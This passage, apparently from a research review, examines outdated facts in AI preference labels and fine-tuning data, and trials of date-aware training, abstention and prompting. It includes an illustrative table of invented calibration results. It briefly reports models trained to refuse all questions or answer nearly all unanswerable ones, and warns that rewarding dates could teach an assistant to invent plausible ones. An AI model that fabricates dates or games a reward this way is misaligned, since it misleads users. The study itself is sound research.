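The cost of the full record would depend on how many facts each answer contains. Niwa and colleagues' annotators took about three minutes per judgement, at $2.50 each. Suppose a developer has 10,000 answers, one fact in ten is volatile, and filling in a record takes as long as one judgement. With one fact per answer, the work would take 50 hours and cost $2,500. With 11 facts per answer, about the average in JSFactCheckBench, it would take 550 hours and cost $27,500. Finding the volatile facts would add time and cost in both cases.

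### Choosing between a plain answer and a dated one

Preference labels also need a rule for choosing between answers, because annotators who favour brevity would otherwise reject the date. This one is likewise a proposal:

1. If only one answer is right on the label date, prefer it, whether or not it has a date.
2. If both are right, the fact is volatile and the question asks about the present, prefer the answer that gives the date for which it holds.
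3. If both are right and either the fact is stable or the question already sets the date, prefer the plain answer.

These examples apply the rule on 10 March 2025 to pairs of answers that are otherwise equally good.

| Question | Plain answer | Dated answer | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the German chancellor? | Olaf Scholz | As of March 2025, Olaf Scholz | Dated |
| Who is the German chancellor? | Olaf Scholz | As of March 2025, Friedrich Merz | Plain |
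| Who was German chancellor in 2023? | Olaf Scholz | As of March 2025, it was Olaf Scholz | Plain |
| What is the symbol for gold? | Au | As of March 2025, Au | Plain |

A general warning such as "this may have changed" should not count as a date. An assistant can add it to any answer, and it doesn't help the user judge how old the information is.

Benchmark graders are already strict about hedges. In SimpleQA, an answer that contradicts the reference is wrong even if the model hedges. In FreshQA's stricter grading mode, a response may warn that its information could be outdated only if the fact has clearly not changed. By that standard, "As of March 2025, Olaf Scholz" would fail in November 2026, since the user asked about the present. The proposed rule does reward the date, because the dated and undated answers are both right on the label date, but only the dated one will remain true.

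The annotator should also note whether the date decided the choice. A developer could then remove or reweight these comparisons if the assistant began adding dates everywhere.

### Changes nobody expects

Annotators can fill in an end date only if they suspect that a fact will change. Zhang and Choi cite the capital of Kazakhstan as a case that requires knowing the country's history. The city took the name Nur-Sultan in 2019 and became Astana again in 2022, after their paper appeared.

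*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) discusses a TruthfulQA reference answer which states that recreational cannabis is illegal in all Asian countries. Thailand decriminalised cannabis after the benchmark came out and later reversed course. A single end date cannot describe an answer that stops being right and then becomes right again, so annotators who re-check an answer need to be able to reopen its validity period as well as close it.

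Pletenev and colleagues sort expired answers in older benchmarks by how predictable the change was. The host of the next Winter Olympics changes on schedule, so an annotator can record an end date. The attorney general for England and Wales changes from time to time, and regular re-checks would catch a new one. Few annotators would have expected Africa's largest economy to change from Nigeria to South Africa, and an annotator would first have to recognise that this answer could change.

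Asking more annotators may not help. A new group of crowdworkers marked 50 SituatedQA test questions and found every one that earlier crowdworkers had marked as changeable, but this test would not have revealed changes that neither group knew about.

### Disagreement over what counts as changeable

The schemes differ widely in how quickly an answer must change to count as changing. *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?* (2024) looks for answers that change yearly. *KNVQA* (2023), a benchmark of questions about images, includes values that change over decades, such as the record for World Cup goals. Jiang and colleagues set no time limit but leave out questions that depend on personal or local context, which could exclude questions about a local minimum wage.

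Estimates for the same dataset therefore differ. For Natural Questions, the two shares given earlier were 10% and 18%, and Zhang and Choi estimate that roughly 16.5% of the questions depend on time or place. Annotators could avoid some of this disagreement by estimating how long an answer will hold, so that the developer could choose the threshold later.

### Caveats on stable facts

Under the preference rule, an annotator who mistakes a stable fact for a volatile one will reward an unnecessary date. Because most facts are stable, even a low error rate can produce many of these mistakes. The new crowdworkers marked 50 questions and wrongly marked three of the 35 stable ones as volatile. At the same error rate, a set of 1,000 questions with 100 volatile ones would produce about 77 false marks alongside the 100 correct ones. More than two fifths of the comparisons that reward a date would then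 concern stable facts.

Automatic marking has the same bias. EG-E5 mistook evergreen questions for mutable ones twice as often as the reverse, and its errors included questions about the area of Liechtenstein and the oldest currency. A reward model trained on such labels might learn to favour answers with dates in general, and the assistant would then add "as of March 2025" to facts that have not changed for centuries.

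A developer could use a date to decide a comparison only if two annotators agree that the fact is volatile. If their mistakes were independent, this would cut the 77 false marks to about seven. The real reduction would probably be smaller. Zhang and Choi found that disagreement was concentrated in ambiguous questions and those that require specialist knowledge, where two annotators could easily make the same mistake.

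## Trials of training and prompting methods that take dates into account

Once annotators have dated their labels, developers can use the dates in training or in prompts. Researchers have tried both, but mostly on news text and short factual questions, and few measured the model's confidence.

### Training text that begins with its year

In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) put the year in front of each training text, such as "year: 2014" for a sentence from 2014. They trained versions of Google's T5 to fill in missing names and dates in news from 2010 to 2018, then tested them on facts from those years and from 2019 and 2020. The scores below are F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

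| Training | Facts from 2010–18 | Facts from 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no dates | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| Nine models, one per year | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| One model, year in front | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The undated model often gave the most newsworthy name regardless of the year. It named Theresa May as head of the British government in 2011, while the dated model named David Cameron. No model predicted the changes after 2018, so the dated model's advantage in the later years came from keeping answers that were still correct.

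The study also tested whether the models' confidence fell for later years. It used 86 statements about the future, such as where the Space Needle or the NBA All-Star Game would be in 2022, and measured how widely each model spread its probability over a fixed list of places. A T5 model without the news training had the same confidence for every year and kind of fact. Both news-trained models had less confidence for later years, especially about facts that change often. In the model given the year before each statement, uncertainty about the more stable facts stayed almost flat until 2022.

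This pattern would be desirable in an assistant trained on dated labels. But Dhingra and colleagues call the evidence qualitative, and they could not compare confidence with accuracy because the answers were not yet known.

Later projects have separated the periods more strictly. *TiMoE* (2025) trains a separate network on each period and answers a dated question using only networks trained on text from that date or earlier. *DatedGPT* (2026) trains a separate model for each yearly cutoff, then applies time-aware instruction tuning. Both designs keep later information out of answers for earlier dates, which matters for testing forecasts. They help less with an assistant that must give current answers. Dhingra and colleagues also point out that a model trained on a single period may not learn how often a fact changes.

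### Fine-tuning a model to a chosen year

In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) varied the answers instead of including dates in the training text. They used Wikipedia tables to build 20,148 questions, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Meta's Llama 2 had a training cutoff of September 2022, but its answers best matched those of 2019.

They fine-tuned the model on 5,000 questions with answers as of a single year, then tested it on questions from other Wikipedia pages. To avoid teaching unfamiliar facts, they chose questions for which the model had already come close to the right answer in ten attempts. In an "adaptive" version, each training answer was the most recent one the model seemed to know, and the model learned to state that answer's year first.

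| Llama 2 70B | F1 against 2021 answers | F1 against 2022 answers | Best F1 against any year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 19.8 | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompt asks for 2022 | 23.9 | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned to 2021 | 29.2 | 20.8 | 56.7 |
| Fine-tuned to 2022 | 23.7 | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Adaptive fine-tuning | 23.5 | 25.7 | 57.9 |

The last column gives credit for an answer that was right in any year from 2000 to 2023. That score hardly changed, so fine-tuning mainly affected which of its stored answers the model gave. For 2022, a plain instruction in the prompt worked almost as well as fine-tuning.

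Fine-tuning could also shift the model towards older answers. Training on answers from 2010 raised its score against that year's answers to up to 2.8 times the original. In another run, the model shifted towards 2017 after the researchers fine-tuned it on Natural Questions. They suspect the age of the dataset's answers caused the shift.

That run is the closest evidence that old demonstrations can make a model give old answers to questions the demonstrations don't cover. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that shifting the years in demonstrations backwards left a model's use of tense almost unchanged, but in this run factual answers did change. This study measured only accuracy, so it supports the broad hypothesis about outdated answers but doesn't show that confidence rose.

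Others have since tried to produce the shift without training. Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2025), in *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering*, ran a phrase such as "2022" through Llama 2, recorded the internal activations and added them to the activations for a question. The 7B model then changed its answer about Japan's current prime minister from Yoshihide Suga to Fumio Kishida, who held the office in 2022. The paper reports results close to those of fine-tuning. In *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026), however, amplifying about 40 internal features linked to a year did not consistently change which period the model treated as the present.

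### Training models to abstain on questions about time

A model could also learn to decline when it can't tell which period's answer applies. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on TimeQA, which pairs questions about particular periods with long documents. Some questions have no answer, such as who the actress Anna Karina's husband was between two of her marriages, and the model should reply "No Answer" to these.

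One study compared supervised fine-tuning with a two-stage method that used fine-tuning on worked reasoning, then reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 point for a correct "No Answer", up to 2 for a right answer, and nothing for a wrong answer or a needless refusal. With the two-stage method, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters gave exactly the right response to 43% of the easier questions and 36% of the harder ones, compared with 40% and 30% for GPT-4o.

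The effect on abstention was less consistent. On the easier questions, the two-stage method raised correct abstention by 20% over supervised fine-tuning alone. On the harder questions, it made the model avoid abstaining and answer unanswerable questions much more often. Supervised fine-tuning made the 1.5B model refuse answerable questions less often, but also answer unanswerable ones more often.

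The clearest counts come from SQuAD v2, a set of general reading questions that the models were not trained on here. It included 1,531 questions without an answer.

| Qwen2.5 model | Training on the easier time questions | Unanswerable questions answered | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 265 | 1,047 |
| 1.5B | Supervised fine-tuning | 479 | 665 |
| 1.5B | Reasoning examples, then reinforcement learning | 1,520 | 4 |
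| 7B | None | 1,338 | 19 |
| 7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 469 | 330 |

Reinforcement learning removed nearly all needless refusals, but the model then answered 99% of the unanswerable questions. After supervised fine-tuning, both models answered about 31% of these questions, which was an increase for the 1.5B model and a decrease for the 7B model.

The mix of training questions also affected how often the model abstained. When 12.4% of the questions were unanswerable, it rarely abstained, and when half were, it always did. The reward probably explains this. Always abstaining earns an average of 0.124 points with the first mix and 0.5 with the second. To match 0.5, a model that always answers would have to average a full point on the answerable questions, which is hard for a small model.

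Answering an unanswerable question is a sign of false confidence, but Zhou and colleagues did not compare stated confidence with accuracy. Their models could also find the evidence in a document, whereas a question about an expired fact may contain nothing to indicate that the answer has changed.

### Whether models can date their own answers

An answer such as "Friedrich Merz, since May 2025" helps a user judge how current it is, provided the date is right. In *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, could give both current facts and the dates on which those facts began. For example, a model could name the King of Sweden correctly and still invent the start of his reign.

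| Subject | Right answer | Right answer and right date | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia topics | 56.9% | 35.2% | 21.7 |
| Same-sex marriage law | 83.5% | 40.7% | 42.8 |
| Netflix shows | 28.6% | 22.4% | 6.2 |

On the Wikipedia topics, nearly two fifths of the right answers came with a wrong date. The gap varied by model, from 7.9 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 36.5 for Gemma 2 27B. These models are now old. A language model checked the dates, with about 91% accuracy.

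The result suggests a risk in rewarding dated answers in preference labels. An annotator knows the label date, but the assistant has to produce a date from memory or from a source. If the reward model scores an answer higher for including any date, the assistant may learn to supply a plausible one. Kim and colleagues did not test phrases such as "as of March 2025", which differ from start dates because they give the time a fact was last known to be true.

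### Asking a model to answer from an earlier date

If a prompt can make a model answer as of an earlier date, it should also be able to limit an old label to the period it came from. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* tested prompts that told models to answer as though their knowledge ended earlier. The prompts worked on about 82.5% of direct questions about facts and 70.0% of questions about words whose meaning had changed.

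The rate fell to 19.2% when the later event affected the answer only indirectly. For example, a model with a simulated cutoff of 2018 should give 2020 as the year of the Tokyo Olympics, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 came after the cutoff. Reasoning models did better on these questions, with about 71% for DeepSeek-R1 and 51% for OpenAI's o3.

In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) improved the results by having the model first restate its cutoff and then recall a relevant fact from before that date. On the indirect questions they kept, GPT-4o chose the right answer 66% of the time, up from 51% with the plain instruction. Asking it to think step by step lowered the figure to 25%, possibly because the reasoning brought up later events.

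The researchers also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether 900 historical events had ever happened, with pretended knowledge cutoffs ranging from nine years before each event to the year of the event. With the plain instruction, success fell from 75% at the earliest cutoff to 67% at the latest. With both recall steps, it stayed between 89% and 91%. Step-by-step reasoning helped on this test, so its effect depends on the kind of question.

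All these prompts are meant to make a model ignore information it learned in training. An assistant with an expired fact instead lacks newer information, and dating the prompt November 2026 can't give it the name of a chancellor who took office after its training cutoff. The date can at most give the model a reason to search or to lower its confidence.

### Side effects of the date in the system prompt

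Adding a date can change answers that have nothing to do with time. Many open models come with a template that writes the current date into the system prompt. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) tested six models on general knowledge, maths, following instructions and coding, changing only that date.

Changing from one date to another between 2024 and 2026 switched a median of 6.6% of test items between right and wrong. Most of the switches cancelled out, so overall scores moved by a median of 2.3 points. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3% of items, about as many as changing the number of questions processed at once. Repeated runs with nothing changed gave identical text.

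None of the eleven evaluation tools that Zahran and colleagues examined fixes the date by default. The researchers recommend fixing, logging and reporting it. In a study of expired labels, therefore, if a model's answer changes on a later date, that alone does not show that the model accounts for the passage of time.

### Choosing a treatment for an expired label

The simplest way to handle an expired label, such as the one from 10 March 2025 that names Olaf Scholz as German chancellor, is to delete it. Existing filters for preference data use other criteria. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) checks pairs with an independent reward model and flags those in which the rejected answer scores higher. This check would miss the Scholz label if the reward model were as old as the labels.

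Deleting expired labels may also bring no visible improvement in overall scores. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in randomly chosen pairs. It took about 16% wrong labels to halve the average gap between the two answers' scores for a small model, and 33% for a larger one. If 3.5% of a set had expired, as in the earlier audit example, a general test might not show any effect from removing those labels. A test on volatile questions could still show a difference, because expired labels don't cancel out as random swaps partly do.

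Lowering a label's weight is the only one of these treatments that researchers have tried on preference data with time in mind. Son and colleagues multiply each pair's loss by a factor that shrinks with age:

weight = γ^(age of the label in time steps)

where γ is between 0 and 1. They simulated changing preferences by switching from one reward model to another as the judge, either suddenly or gradually. They report better results than ordinary DPO when preferences changed and equal results when they did not.

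With monthly steps and γ at 0.95, a label 20 months older than the newest has a weight of 0.36, whether it concerns a chancellor or the symbol for gold. A developer could instead weight each label by the probability that its fact still holds, much as Zhang and Choi discounted confidence by predicted duration. At 0.25 changes a year, the chancellor label would have a weight of 0.66, while the gold label would keep a weight of 1. No published study appears to have tried this weighting. Neither method reverses an old label, so if every label on a question names Scholz, the model still learns his name, but more slowly.

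Refreshing a demonstration means replacing the outdated name, but for a preference pair, someone has to judge the answers again. Dhingra and colleagues tested refreshing on news text by continuing to train on an equal mixture of 2019 articles and older ones. After 10,000 further steps, the model trained with the year in front of each text matched one retrained from scratch for 300,000 steps, with little loss on older facts. The model trained without the years lost more of its earlier knowledge. Refreshed labels can also be newer than the model's knowledge and so cause the damage to other answers described earlier.

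Putting the label date in the prompt keeps the old label true. The answer to "On 10 March 2025, who is the German chancellor?" will always be "Olaf Scholz". In a preference pair, the date would appear before both answers, so the reward model's score could depend on it. The model would need examples from several dates to learn how the answer varies, and the deployed assistant would need the real date. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned a model with a year in the system prompt. The model learned to repeat the year, but its tenses hardly changed, so the date may not affect every part of an answer.

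Finally, the developer could replace the answer with one that runs a web search or tells the user where to check. Such a label lasts as long as the source does. The most similar tests, which are of abstention, suggest that too many of these labels would lead to needless searches or refusals. Retrieval can also return text from the wrong period. On Kim and colleagues' questions about who led the host country of a given Olympics, retrieved Wikipedia passages raised GPT-4o's score from 79% to 90% but lowered GPT-4's from 67% to 35%.

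| Treatment | Nearest test | Tested on preference data? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Gekhman and colleagues removed unfamiliar facts from demonstrations | By quality score, apparently not by date |
| Lower the weight | Son and colleagues discounted older pairs | Yes, with simulated changes in preference |
| Refresh | Dhingra and colleagues added newer news text | Apparently not for expired facts |
| Add the date to the prompt | Dhingra and colleagues put years before news text | Apparently not |
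| Point to a current source | Zhou and colleagues trained abstention | Apparently not |

Adding the date to the prompt looks the most promising for labels with a reliable date, since it keeps the information and removes the error. If the date is unknown, deleting the label is safer than guessing its date, though this also discards anything useful a model could learn from it about clarity or tone. Both judgements are inferences, because nobody has compared the five treatments on the same data.

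### Reporting calibration by volatility and time gap

A trial of any of these methods needs more than one calibration figure. A good starting point is to use Dhingra and colleagues' division of facts into those that change often, rarely or never, and to track calibration for each group over successive years. The trial should also report each group's accuracy.

The tester first sorts the questions into volatile and stable, without looking at which answers later changed. Each question then needs an answer key for every query date. If the model sees no date and has no search, the tester can score one set of saved answers against each key. Otherwise the model has to answer again on each date, with that date fixed in the prompt.

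The invented results below are for one model and 1,000 questions of each kind. Excess confidence covers only the questions the model answered.

| Questions | Time gap | Answered | Average confidence | Accuracy | Excess confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Under 6 months | 980 | 0.92 | 0.88 | +0.04 |
| Stable | 18 to 24 months | 980 | 0.92 | 0.88 | +0.04 |
| Volatile | Under 6 months | 900 | 0.88 | 0.82 | +0.06 |
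| Volatile | 18 to 24 months | 900 | 0.87 | 0.57 | +0.30 |

Excess confidence rose by 0.24 on volatile questions but did not rise on stable questions, which act as a control. If results on the stable questions had also changed, the date in the prompt or some other change in the test could have caused the rise. Using several nearby dates for each time gap would average out much of the switching that Zahran and colleagues found.

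The increase of 0.24 measures the effect of time on this model, whatever the source of its outdated facts. To find how much of the increase is due to expired labels, the tester has to repeat the table for a copy of the model trained with those labels deleted, refreshed or dated, and compare the two increases.

The table should also include ECE, which needs more answers than the signed average because chance errors in different confidence bands can't cancel out. With 900 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy of 0.57 is about ±0.03. Token probability and verbalised confidence need separate columns.

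The "answered" column shows whether a model looks well calibrated only because it declines every hard question. For volatile questions, the tester should also count refusals separately for facts that changed and facts that did not. A useful treatment would make the model decline or search more often when the old answer has expired, but not when it is still correct, as when an office-holder is still in place.
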